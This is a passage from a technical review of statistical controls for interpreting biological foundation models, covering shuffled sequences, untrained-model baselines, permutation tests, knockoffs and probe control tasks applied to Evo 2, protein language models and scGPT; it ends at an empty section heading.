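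In some genomes, f/19746 fired cleanly within the prophages. In others it gave a noisy signal throughout, or fired at scattered places outside them. Lindsey and colleagues measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of true and false positives and negatives:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

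An MCC of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means chance performance. The invented disulfide-bond feature with an F1 of 0.69 also has an MCC of 0.69. The two measures differ for a unit that always fires, because its MCC is 0 by convention, however common the concept is.

The single prophage feature reached an average MCC of 0.636, close to the 0.680 of a small neural network that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Evo 2's dense activations to classify DNA fragments. It came this close even though the autoencoder's training used no prophage labels. However, people did use knowledge of prophages to pick the feature from the dictionary.

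The classifier serves as an upper reference for the feature because it estimates how much of the prophage signal in the activations can be used after training on labels. A null would instead estimate the score a detector gets without the component under test. Lindsey and colleagues could have provided one by repeating the search with random directions, or with an autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained Evo 2. They report neither for f/19746, nor a score for the best single neuron. The feature comes within 0.044 of the classifier, but we do not know how far it scores above what a search through random features would find.

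The reference isn't a strict upper limit either. The classifier learned from separate fragments of viral and bacterial genomes, and scanning a whole bacterial genome is harder. geNomad, a conventional tool that combines a neural network with searches for known viral genes, scored 0.794 on the same task.

Post-processing also has a large effect on these scores. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled the scores within each genome because the background signal varies between genomes, then smoothed them along the sequence, merged nearby hits and removed short ones. These steps raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680, a gain more than five times as large as the gap between classifier and feature. They tuned the settings for each model, apparently on the same 80 genomes, so both scores may be somewhat too high.

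Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the feature may perform unevenly because Evo 2 was trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or because the model spreads the prophage signal over several units. A classifier on several features, like the one Hinjos and Urcelay used for proteins, would help distinguish these explanations. If a classifier on 20 features matched the dense one in the genomes where f/19746 fails, a spread-out signal would be the better explanation.

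### Untrained models on DNA tasks

LAMBDA does include untrained models in another experiment. Lindsey and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell viral fragments from an equal number of bacterial ones, using activations from several genome models and from the same architectures with random weights. They kept closely related viral genomes in the same split, and did the same for bacteria of the same genus. The table gives the MCC for the longest fragments they used with each model.

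| Model | Fragment length (nucleotides) | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 8,000 | 0.979 | 0.418 |
| Evo 2 | 8,000 | 0.974 | 0.704 |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 8,000 | 0.951 | 0.583 |
| megaDNA | 8,000 | 0.910 | 0.260 |
| Caduceus | 8,000 | 0.835 | 0.723 |
| DNABERT-2 | 4,000 | 0.734 | 0.650 |

Training raises every model's score, but the untrained scores are far from zero and vary widely between architectures. The untrained Evo 2 scores nearly as high as the trained DNABERT-2. A biological study therefore needs an untrained version of the model it interprets, because a baseline from another architecture could be badly wrong. These scores can't serve as the missing null for f/19746, because the classifiers use the whole vector and the fragments are easier to classify than whole genomes.

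The untrained models probably pick up simple differences in composition between viral and bacterial DNA. Lindsey and colleagues also shuffled the nucleotides within each fragment, which preserves the proportion of G and C. The trained models' MCC fell to between 0 and about 0.13, so this proportion alone explains little of their performance. But shuffling also destroys codons and other short sequences, whose frequencies may differ between viruses and bacteria. The control therefore can't show whether the trained models use these frequencies or longer patterns, such as the order of genes.

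On other DNA tasks, pretraining may not help. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work in which randomly initialised models matched or beat pretrained ones at predicting enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, and chemical marks on histones, the proteins that package DNA. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites a similar finding from 2026. Lindsey and colleagues attribute such results to overly easy benchmarks. Even if they are right, a feature that matches enhancer annotations is weak evidence that the model has learned biology until an untrained model has failed the same test.

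Studies that match features to DNA annotations have mostly not run this control. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* matched 8,192 HyenaDNA features to binding sites for transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) on human chromosome 14. It reports precision, recall and F1, but no scores for neurons, an untrained HyenaDNA or shuffled sequences. Some of the features detect a single nucleotide, and an untrained model could also have such features. The binding sites are only a slightly harder test, because they come from JASPAR, a database that predicts them by searching the DNA for short patterns. A match therefore shows that a feature responds to such a pattern, but doesn't show that HyenaDNA has learned where the proteins bind in a cell.

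Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, used a stricter set of negatives for antibiotic resistance genes. They paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same genome, usually of similar length and GC content, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the species. A linear classifier on Evo 2's dense activations reached an AUROC of 0.888, and one that learned which positions to weight most reached 0.977.

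They also searched the 32,768 features of the published Evo 2 autoencoder and found two that were more active on genes for resistance to macrolides, a class of antibiotics, than on other resistance genes. They judged these features less consistent than the classifiers, but noted that the comparison was uneven because the classifiers were trained on this kind of data and the autoencoder was not. They selected and displayed the two features on the same data, and described them as candidates that still need independent validation.

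## Shuffled protein sequences and amino acid composition

Lindsey and colleagues' shuffling control for DNA also works for proteins. Researchers shuffle a protein's residues, which preserves its length and amino acid counts, and run the model on the shuffled sequence. If a biological signal is as strong in the shuffled protein as in the real one, amino acid composition may be enough to explain it. This is a serious possibility because composition carries a lot of information about a protein. Membrane proteins are rich in hydrophobic residues, many secreted proteins are rich in cysteine, and related proteins have similar compositions from shared ancestry.

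### Protein families and average similarity

*Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, applies this control to six families from Pfam, a database of protein families and domains. It covers four protein language models (ESM-2, ProtBERT, ProtXLNet and ProteinBERT). At every layer, it compares the average cosine similarity between proteins in the same family (In) with the average between proteins in different families (Out), using both the ratio In/Out and the difference In − Out.

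Shuffled sequences closely tracked the real ones on both measures across families and models, and often matched or exceeded them. Both measures should have fallen after shuffling if the models grouped proteins by recognising their motifs. ProtBERT's ratio peaked in the middle layers for both real and shuffled proteins. ProtXLNet's ratio rose with depth, but it was usually as high or higher for shuffled proteins. The paper concludes that amino acid composition accounts for much of the apparent family signal.

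Some of this similarity follows from how researchers usually get a single vector for a whole protein, which is to average over its residues. Before the first layer, the average is

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_a p_a\,\mathbf{e}_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of amino acid $a$ in the protein and $\mathbf{e}_a$ is its input vector. Some models add a term for position, but its average depends only on the protein's length. Shuffling therefore leaves the average at the input exactly as it was, and the later layers build on that input.

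Cosine similarity is also an insensitive measure for these models. *A Look at the Isotropy of Pretrained Protein Language Models* (2025) finds that their embeddings are highly anisotropic, meaning that the vectors are concentrated in a few directions. It also finds that distances between embeddings reliably reflect evolutionary relatedness only for very similar proteins. Suppose all proteins share one large component, and the part that differs between them has a tenth of that component's squared length. If the differing parts have a cosine similarity of 0.6 within families and 0 between them, the full vectors have similarities of 0.96 within families and 0.91 between them, a ratio of only 1.06.

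This may be why ESM-2 separated the six families only weakly even with real sequences, although InterPLM found features for many protein domains in the same family of models. Because the separation was weak, the control could account for little.

The result is even less informative about features that respond to particular residues. Suppose an active-site feature contributes to three residues of a 300-residue protein, and each contribution is as long as the protein's average vector and perpendicular to it. Averaging over all 300 residues reduces the contribution to 1% of that length, so the protein's average vectors with and without the feature have a cosine similarity of 0.99995. Average similarity would barely change if the feature vanished after shuffling. Researchers have to measure the feature itself to find out whether it depends on composition.

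Other evidence shows that the models' embeddings contain more than composition. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, trained linear classifiers on averaged embeddings to tell proteins of human viruses from cellular proteins. Their baselines were protein length, the frequencies of the 20 amino acids and the frequencies of the 400 possible adjacent pairs. The embeddings beat the best of these baselines at every model size, and the larger models reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, although no test protein had a close relative in the training data.

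### The amino acid identity baseline

For features that respond to single residues, there is a simpler check than shuffling. Take a feature that fires on every cysteine and nothing else, and score it against disulfide bonds. Its recall is always 1, and its precision is the share $p$ of cysteines that carry the annotation, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The table uses invented numbers, with 10,000 residues of which 200 are cysteines.

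| Share of cysteines annotated | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.991 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.992 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.994 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

The same feature is used in every row, and it does not distinguish bonded from unbonded cysteines. Its F1 still exceeds InterPLM's cutoff of 0.5 when more than a third of the cysteines carry the label. Its AUROC is always above 0.99, for the same reason that a tyrosine detector scores well on phosphotyrosine.

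The share of cysteines labeled as disulfide-bonded is low in Swiss-Prot as a whole. Its disulfide bonds involve at most about 285,000 cysteines, or around 10% of the total if its proteins average five cysteines each. At that share, a cysteine detector has an F1 of only 0.18, as the first row of the table shows. This is consistent with the result for the weight-shuffled ESM-2, whose amino acid features matched no biological concept. It also makes RumiFold's feature for disulfide cysteines more convincing, because a cysteine detector could reach that feature's F1 of 0.75 only if 60% of the cysteines in the test proteins had the label.

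But the share depends on which proteins a study includes. It could be several times higher if a study takes its negatives from the same proteins as its positives, because this leaves out all proteins without a disulfide bond. Each study therefore has to score amino acid identity on its own data, by treating "is a cysteine", "is a leucine" and so on as 20 extra units and selecting and scoring them in the same way as the features. This needs no model and almost no computation. For zinc-binding sites, the baseline should also include small sets of amino acids, such as cysteine and histidine together.

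*Beyond Random Splits* includes a baseline of this kind for predicting how mutations cause drug resistance. Predictions from amino acid identities alone had a correlation of 0.49 with the measured effects, compared with 0.55 for the best inputs tested. Without this baseline, the 0.55 would have looked like much better evidence for the richer inputs. On proteins absent from the training data, every correlation dropped to between 0.04 and 0.15.

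Shuffling can mislead at the level of residues if researchers don't decide whether the labels move with their residues. If they do, the cysteine detector keeps the same F1, which correctly shows that it detects cysteines regardless of context. If the labels stay at their old positions, its F1 collapses. In the row with 25% annotated, the detector would hit about one of the 50 labelled positions by chance, for an F1 of 0.008. F1 would drop only because the labels no longer match the cysteines, but researchers could mistake the drop for proof that the feature uses context.

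### Which concepts are at risk

*General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) shows how much the risk differs between concepts. Mungall and Joachimiak asked general-purpose language models to annotate 60 proteins, then to annotate shuffled versions of the same proteins. The experiment tests written answers rather than features, but the concepts are similar to those in Swiss-Prot.

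The three strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, assigned a Pfam domain to 1, 0 and 0 of the 60 shuffled sequences, but predicted a transmembrane helix in 12, 15 and 15. Mungall and Joachimiak point out that these predictions need not be mistakes. A transmembrane helix is a stretch of around 20 mostly hydrophobic residues, and a shuffled membrane protein can still contain one by chance. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, assigned domains to 28 of the shuffled sequences, so the control also detects models that annotate too freely.

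Some concepts are defined by amino acid composition. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* lists 967 features, about 6% of its dictionary, under compositional bias, meaning regions with an unusual excess of certain amino acids. A feature that keeps firing on such regions after a shuffle is working correctly. This is a problem only when researchers cite composition-based features as evidence that a model has learned something more complex.

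Amino acid composition is especially likely to explain a feature's match to an annotation when the sequences are short peptides. In *Molecular Fingerprints Are Strong Models for Peptide Function Prediction* (2025), classifiers used counts of small chemical substructures to predict peptide functions. Completely shuffling the training sequences lowered performance by no more than about 4%. On these benchmarks, composition and very short patterns are nearly sufficient to predict function, so a feature that performs equally well need not use longer-range order.

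### Shuffles that keep more than composition

A full shuffle destroys both short words and long motifs, so it can't show which of them a feature depends on. Sequence analysts have long used stricter shuffles to judge whether an alignment is better than chance.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What may explain a signal that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Single residues, anywhere in the protein | Length, count of each amino acid | Amino acid identity or overall composition |
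| Preserving short words | Also the count of each pair or triplet of neighbours | Short local patterns |
| Within windows | Composition of each stretch, approximate position | Hydrophobic or charged stretches, or location in the chain |

Shuffling a sequence while keeping its words takes more care than shuffling single letters. *uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes an exact method. To preserve pairs, the method draws a point for each kind of letter and an arrow for each adjacent pair in the sequence. The original sequence is a walk that uses every arrow once, and any other walk that does so between the same two end points gives a sequence with the same pairs. For the DNA sequence AATAT, the only alternative is ATAAT. The method picks each possible walk with equal probability.

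A shuffle that preserves the counts of short words, such as pairs or triplets, suits DNA better than proteins as the words get longer. There are only 16 possible pairs of nucleotides but 400 pairs of amino acids. A protein of 300 residues has 299 adjacent pairs, so many kinds of pair occur only once. If the shuffle must preserve triplets, each of those pairs has to be followed by the same residue as in the original, and long pieces of the protein may survive unchanged. A feature that still fires on them could be detecting an intact motif. Preserving only pairs is therefore safer for most proteins. For DNA, preserving triplets in coding regions, or shuffling whole codons, would help determine whether genome models use short words or longer patterns, which Lindsey and colleagues' nucleotide shuffle left open.

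Window shuffles cut the sequence into short stretches and shuffle each one separately. *Statistical distributions of optimal global alignment scores of random protein sequences* uses windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 residues, and FASTA's *Statistical Significance from Shuffles* recommends the approach for transmembrane proteins, where local composition matters. A full shuffle scatters the hydrophobic residues of a transmembrane helix over the whole chain, but a shuffle within windows of 10 leaves the hydrophobic stretch in place. If a feature still activates after the window shuffle but not after the full shuffle, local composition or position is the likely cause. The same test is useful for signal peptides, which have a hydrophobic stretch at the start of the chain.

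### Shuffled proteins are unnatural inputs

All these shuffles produce sequences unlike anything in the training data. To measure how far this moves the models' representations, Bigot and colleagues included shuffled and random sequences in a principal component analysis of embeddings, which finds the directions of greatest variation. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, the first direction explained 54.3% of the variance and closely followed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts masked residues (rank correlation 0.93). Real cellular proteins lay at one end and shuffled proteins towards the other. The direction also appeared when they analysed each group of natural proteins alone, so it is not just a product of adding the shuffled sequences.

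A shift that large can switch features on or off regardless of what they represent. If shuffling moves every activation vector in the same direction, it raises or lowers the weighted sum that determines whether a feature fires, unless the feature's encoder weights are perpendicular to the shift. A feature may therefore stop firing because shuffling destroyed its motif or because the shift pushed the sum below the feature's threshold.

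Kaushik and Re's (2026) study of antibiotic resistance, *Computational mapping of resistance-relevant signals in proteins*, shows this ambiguity. Their classifiers combined ESM-2 embeddings with simpler sequence statistics and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 on real proteins and 0.57 to 0.65 on scrambled ones. Kaushik and Re take the drop as evidence that the classifiers rely on real biological features. But one classifier labelled almost every scrambled protein as a resistance protein (recall 0.99, precision 0.51). Classifiers trained only on the simpler statistics, including composition, scored 0.82 to 0.85 on real proteins. Scrambling preserves composition, so some of that signal should have remained usable. At least part of the drop probably comes from testing the classifiers on a kind of input they had never seen.

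The random neighbour score, which R. Prabakaran and Yana Bromberg of Emory University published in *Nature Methods* in 2026, uses this shift to measure reliability. Bromberg Lab's *Measuring representational uncertainty* defines it as the fraction of a protein's nearest neighbours in embedding space that are synthetic, non-biological sequences. If 30 of a protein's 100 nearest neighbours are synthetic, its score is 0.3. Clark (2026), in *Accuracy test for protein language models shines light into AI ‘black box’*, reports that natural proteins mostly group together, away from a region that the researchers call the "junkyard". The embeddings of high-scoring proteins often fail to capture meaningful biology, so a feature's response to these proteins is less trustworthy.

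If the randomly generated reference sequences differ from natural proteins in amino acid composition, a protein can get a low score because of its composition alone. Shuffled copies of natural proteins, which have the same composition as the originals, would be a stricter reference. With either reference, the score applies to the embedding of a whole protein and doesn't show which features are reliable.

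Researchers can also control for composition without creating unnatural sequences. The amino acid identity baseline does this for individual residues. For whole proteins, *Family-Specialized Transformer for L-cystathionine gamma-lyase Engineering and Its Structural Interpretation* permutes the labels instead of the sequences. It sorts 11,189 proteins into 25 groups of similar length and composition, then permutes the labels within each group 500 times. Proteins in a group match only roughly in composition, because the grouping reduces each protein's composition to a single number, the first principal component.

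A third option is to change a single residue. Mungall and Joachimiak replaced catalytic residues in 38 enzymes and, as decoys, made the same type of substitution at positions with no known function. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both classified all 58 decoys as active, but Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of the 58 catalytic mutants as active and Opus 5.5 only 8. The two kinds of mutant have almost the same composition and are equally close to a natural protein, so neither property explains the difference.

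The same design could test a disulfide feature. Researchers would replace one cysteine of a bonded pair with serine and record the feature's activation on the other cysteine. The activation should hardly change if the feature only detects cysteine. If the feature represents the bond, the activation should fall, and by more than when researchers replace an unbonded cysteine elsewhere in the protein.

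## Permuted and matched labels in 141 tests of single-cell models

Shuffling a protein sequence can change a model's activations just because the result is unnatural. Permuting the labels avoids this problem because it leaves the real sequences unchanged.

### How a permutation test works

A permutation test starts with the score of a feature on a concept, such as an F1 of 0.69 for disulfide bonds. The researcher then reassigns the labels at random, keeping the number of labelled residues the same, and calculates the score again. After repeating this $N$ times, they count how many reassignments scored at least as high as the real labels. If that number is $b$, the p-value is

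$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+N}$$

The added ones count the real labels, which are also one possible assignment. If the feature and the concept are unrelated, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ scores, so it comes first with probability $1/(N+1)$. With 20 permutations, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however good the match is.

Many published studies use $b/N$ instead, which is too small. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that with 20 permutations and a threshold of 0.05, this formula gives false positives 9.5% of the time. It can also give a p-value of zero, which stays significant under any correction for multiple testing. In a test of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

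A search through many features and concepts must also correct for the number of pairs it tests. For each permutation, the researcher repeats the whole search and records only the highest score of any pair, called the maximum statistic. A real score is significant if few of the recorded maxima reach it. The alternative is to test each pair separately and divide the significance threshold by the number of pairs. For four million pairs, that requires a p-value below about one in 80 million, and so at least 80 million permutations. The maximum statistic can reach a corrected p-value of 0.001 with 999 permutations.

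Its weakness is that rare concepts produce the highest chance scores. Pure noise can reach an AUROC of 0.83 on a concept with ten labelled residues, so a real match of 0.80 on a common concept would not stand out. The min-P variant converts each score to a p-value and records the smallest, which puts rare and common concepts on the same scale but needs many more permutations. With four million pairs and 100,000 permutations, about 40 pairs would reach the smallest possible p-value by chance in every permutation, so no real match could have a lower one.

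### Which labels can trade places

The test is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every reassignment would be equally likely if the feature and the concept were unrelated. Residue labels in a protein usually aren't exchangeable, because both domain labels and feature activations come in long runs.

In a hypothetical set of 100 proteins of 300 residues each, a concept labels every residue in 10 proteins, and an unrelated feature fires on every residue in 10 proteins chosen at random. There is about a 26% chance that the two sets share at least two proteins, and so overlap by 600 residues or more. But permuting single residues gives an expected overlap of 300 with a standard deviation of about 16, which puts an overlap of 600 about 19 standard deviations above the mean. Permuting whole proteins would give the correct probability. So would sliding the labels along the sequence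 if the labeled runs are short compared with the whole sequence, as in the Boltz-1 study by Jedryszek and colleagues.

A second problem arises because single-cell studies often label pairs of genes, such as a transcription factor and a gene it regulates. Such pairs tend to be co-expressed, meaning their activity rises and falls together across cells, and models tend to place co-expressed genes close together. A free permutation also breaks the link between the labels and co-expression, so a model that has learned only co-expression would pass the test. This concern is realistic because *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that the attention patterns of scGPT and Geneformer added nothing to simple gene-level measures for predicting the effects of perturbing a gene.

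The remedy is to permute labels only among pairs with similar co-expression. The same method can control for other confounders, such as gene frequency in single-cell models or genomic distance in chromatin models.

### Five controls on scGPT

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, February 2026) compares controls of different strictness on 141 hypotheses, mostly about scGPT. It studies gene embeddings rather than sparse autoencoder features. A gene's embedding is the model's activation vector for that gene, averaged over cells, at each of 12 layers. The hypotheses include that these embeddings form loops, that regulators lie near their targets, and that scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes similarly.

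Each test used three random seeds and 160 to 350 genes from an immune tissue dataset or one of two lung datasets. The regulatory labels came from databases such as TRRUST, which records whether a transcription factor activates or represses a gene. For predictions of regulatory pairs, the score is the gain in AUROC over a simpler baseline. A hypothesis passes a control if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores under that control.

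| Control, from lenient to strict | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled embedding features | Embedding values, shuffled independently (20–24 times) | The values themselves |
| Permuted edge labels | Which gene pairs count as regulatory (120–200 times) | Embeddings, number of regulatory pairs |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Which genes are neighbours in a graph of nearest genes | How many neighbours each gene has |
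| Permutation within co-expression strata | Labels, but only among pairs with similar co-expression and numbers of neighbours | The link between labels and co-expression |
| Maximum over all nulls | The threshold, which is the highest 95th percentile of any control | Everything else |

The first control is easy to pass because almost any real dataset has correlated coordinates, and shuffling destroys the correlations. The last one takes the maximum over controls rather than hypotheses, so unlike the similarly named maximum statistic, it doesn't correct for having tested 141 hypotheses.

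About 27 hypotheses were positive under their first control, and fewer than 15 under the strictest. Some large effects disappeared under stricter controls. One set of features, a "finite-state grammar" built on biological annotations, raised AUROC by 0.112 and improved it in all six combinations of tissue and data split, but outperformed its null in only one. Diffusion distance, which measures how easily a random walk gets from one gene to another, raised AUROC by 0.017. That gain shrank to 0.008 against the co-expression control and was no longer significant in two of the three tissues.

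In the strictest audit, the margin over the threshold averaged +0.012 in immune tissue, −0.008 in lung and −0.023 in the second lung dataset. None of the 24 tests of the loops against rewiring was significant.

None of the five controls uses an untrained scGPT. This matters most for the finding Kendiukhov considers most robust, that scGPT and Geneformer arrange genes similarly, with an average canonical correlation of 0.80. Both models were given expression data from the same tissues, so some of the agreement may come from the data. Two untrained models might also partly agree, and running them would show how much.

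### Small p-values from 20 shuffles

For the strongest layer in lung, the loops have a reported p-value of 0.006 against shuffled embeddings. But the test used only 20 shuffles, which can't give a p-value below 0.048, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A normal approximation doesn't account for the reported value either, since the z-score of 3.21 would give a p-value of about 0.0007 (one-sided) or 0.0013 (two-sided).

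The likely explanation is that the value combines the three random seeds. Fisher's method merges $k$ independent p-values into one by comparing

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

with a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. If the real embeddings beat all 20 shuffles in each of the three seeds, every $p_i$ is 1/21 and the combined value is 0.0056. The same calculation works for the agreement between scGPT and Geneformer, which has a reported p-value of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ across three tissues. Three tests that each beat 160 permutations give exactly that number.

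If this is right, both values are the smallest that the design could produce. We can tell from them that the real data beat every shuffle, but not by how much. Both values are also valid only if the tests are independent, and they may not be. The three seeds draw different genes from the same tissue and model, so a quirk of that tissue could affect all of them. Combining layers would be worse, because each layer builds on the one before. Twelve layers that each beat 20 shuffles would still give a combined p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. Running 1,000 shuffles per test would be a better way to get small p-values.

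The small number of shuffles also makes the threshold unreliable, because the 95th percentile of 20 scores depends almost entirely on the highest one or two. The strictest control uses the largest of several such estimates, which tends to set the threshold too high.

### An AI agent as the experimenter

An AI agent based on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 ran the whole screen over 52 rounds. One part wrote and ran the code for each experiment, and another read all the earlier results and proposed two to four new hypotheses.

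An advantage of this screen is that the agent recorded every failure, including about 70 clearly negative results that a conventional study might never have published. But the screen also makes the multiple-testing problem harder. If all 141 hypotheses were false and each had a 5% chance of passing its first control, about seven would pass, well below the 27 that did. That estimate assumes the hypotheses were fixed in advance, but the agent built on earlier successes, so later hypotheses had already benefited from chance patterns in the same data. *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a similar screen of another 183 hypotheses on scGPT.

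The second lung dataset was meant as a safeguard, and the agent didn't use it to tune parameters. But its results apparently went into the reports that guided the next round, so it was not fully held out. A tissue withheld from the agent until the end would be a much better check.

### Can a control be too strict?

A stricter control, such as matching on co-expression, can remove real biology along with the confounder, because when a transcription factor activates a gene, the two often become co-expressed as a result. Passing this control is good evidence that the embeddings contain something beyond co-expression. But a hypothesis that fails may still describe regulation that the model learned through co-expression, which is probably how a model trained on expression data would learn most regulation.

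Matching also reduces statistical power. The control sorts pairs by five levels of co-expression and five of neighbour count, giving up to 25 groups. If a test had 100 regulatory pairs, each of 25 groups would contain four on average. Permuting the labels changes nothing in a group where all or none of the pairs are regulatory, so that group contributes no information.

The rewiring control has a different problem. In a graph of nearest neighbours, two neighbours of a gene are often neighbours of each other, forming triangles that close off short loops. Rewiring keeps the number of links but destroys most of these triangles, so it tends to create more open loops than a nearest-neighbour graph normally has. Real embeddings could then fail all 24 tests even if their loops reflected biology, so I read this result as evidence about the control as much as about scGPT.

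In other cases the strict control clearly works as intended. The strongest single result came from combining clusters of gene embeddings with TRRUST's records of activation and repression, which raised AUROC by 0.094. Adding annotations from other databases increased the gain to as much as 0.134, but then no group of tests beat its null. The control should remove the contribution of these extra annotations because they don't come from scGPT.

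Kendiukhov offers two explanations for the concentration in immune tissue. Immune cells may have more clearly separated regulatory programmes, or the databases may cover them better. If coverage is the reason, lung signals would fail because correct predictions missing from the databases count as errors. The controls can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure how strong a signal must be for the test to detect it.

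### Planting a signal

Researchers can measure this by planting a signal of known strength, as *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) does. The system searches for simple rules linking DNA or RNA sequences to a biological label. It refits every model on permuted labels, then tests each candidate property, such as the density of CG pairs, against 100,000 permutations of the labels of held-out sequences. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 10⁻⁵. The system uses three corrections for multiple testing, including min-P.

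Saveliev and colleagues check the procedure with two further runs. The first uses random labels, so the procedure should find nothing. The second uses simulated labels that depend moderately on five properties of the real sequences, and the procedure should find those five. A negative result on the real labels is informative only if the procedure can recover a simulated effect of similar size.

The same check would help interpret the lung results. For the lung genes, a researcher could simulate regulatory labels that depend on the embeddings about as strongly as the real labels do in immune tissue, while keeping the labels' link to co-expression. If the strictest control also rejected this simulated signal, its rejection of the real one would be weak evidence against that signal.

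SeqMaestro doesn't fully solve the exchangeability problem. In one of its case studies, 5,789 DNA segments come from 1,362 larger domains. Saveliev and colleagues keep each domain on one side of the split between training and held-out data, which prevents leakage. But the permutations still treat held-out segments from the same domain as independent.

### Knockoffs

Permuting the labels is also a poor way to judge the importance of one feature in a classifier that uses many, because it breaks the labels' link to every feature at once. Saveliev and colleagues point out that the permuted fits are not a valid comparison for one feature's weight if any other feature has a real link to the label.

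Model-X knockoffs make the comparison feature by feature. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label beyond what the originals provide. They then train a classifier on originals and copies together, and subtract the size of the copy's weight from that of the original. If a feature adds nothing to the others, this difference $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The researcher selects all features with $W \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

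$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder for the smallest Pythia model. The task was to separate positive from negative film reviews. With $q$ = 0.1, the method selected 129 features, so at most 11 others can have had an equally large negative difference.

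Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also miss the threshold because it is weak or overlaps with another feature. The guarantee is also less reliable here because the knockoff copies follow a normal distribution, while real features are often zero. For biology, choosing the most active features would discard many that respond to rare domains. Knockoffs also can't show that training the dictionary mattered, since a random direction with a real link to the label could also pass.

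### Control tasks for probes

Random labels have a different use in tests of probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A probe may score well because the activations represent the property, or because the probe has memorised which words have it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to distinguish between these explanations.

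Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe and a small neural network were equally accurate on the real task but differed in selectivity.

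| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels per word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

An ordinary permutation test would miss this difference because it measures only the agreement that chance produces, not how much a probe can achieve by memorising, as a control task does. If the labels were permuted freely, "run" would be a noun in one sentence and an adverb in the next, with no pattern to learn. Neither probe could then predict held-out labels better than by guessing from their frequencies, so both would look equally impressive on the real labels.

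Low selectivity can come from the model's activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy, so the score also depends on how clearly the activations identify each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

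*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of random label to test probes that predict whether a language model recovers from a given state in its reasoning. One control gives each position in the reasoning a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detect more than position.

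Control tasks suit single-cell models much better than single amino acids, because almost any probe could memorise labels for 20 amino acids. A gene keeps its Gene Ontology terms in every cell, so a probe trained on some cells can score well on others just by recognising the gene. Holding out genes instead of cells prevents this. Kendiukhov held out either the regulators or their targets, so a probe could still memorise the other gene in each pair. Giving each gene a random label would show how much this memorisation improves the probe's score.

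## Gene set enrichment in single-cell models: trained features against random directions

Kendiukhov's March 2026 atlas of Geneformer and scGPT, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, makes the broadest claim that single-cell models have learned biology. It reports that 43,241 of 82,525 Geneformer features (52.4%) and 7,595 of 24,527 scGPT features (31.0%) match at least one entry in a biological database, but it includes neither an untrained model nor a random dictionary for comparison. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, November 2026) added a random baseline for scGPT and found that random directions matched pathways at least as often as trained features did.

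### What one significant term requires

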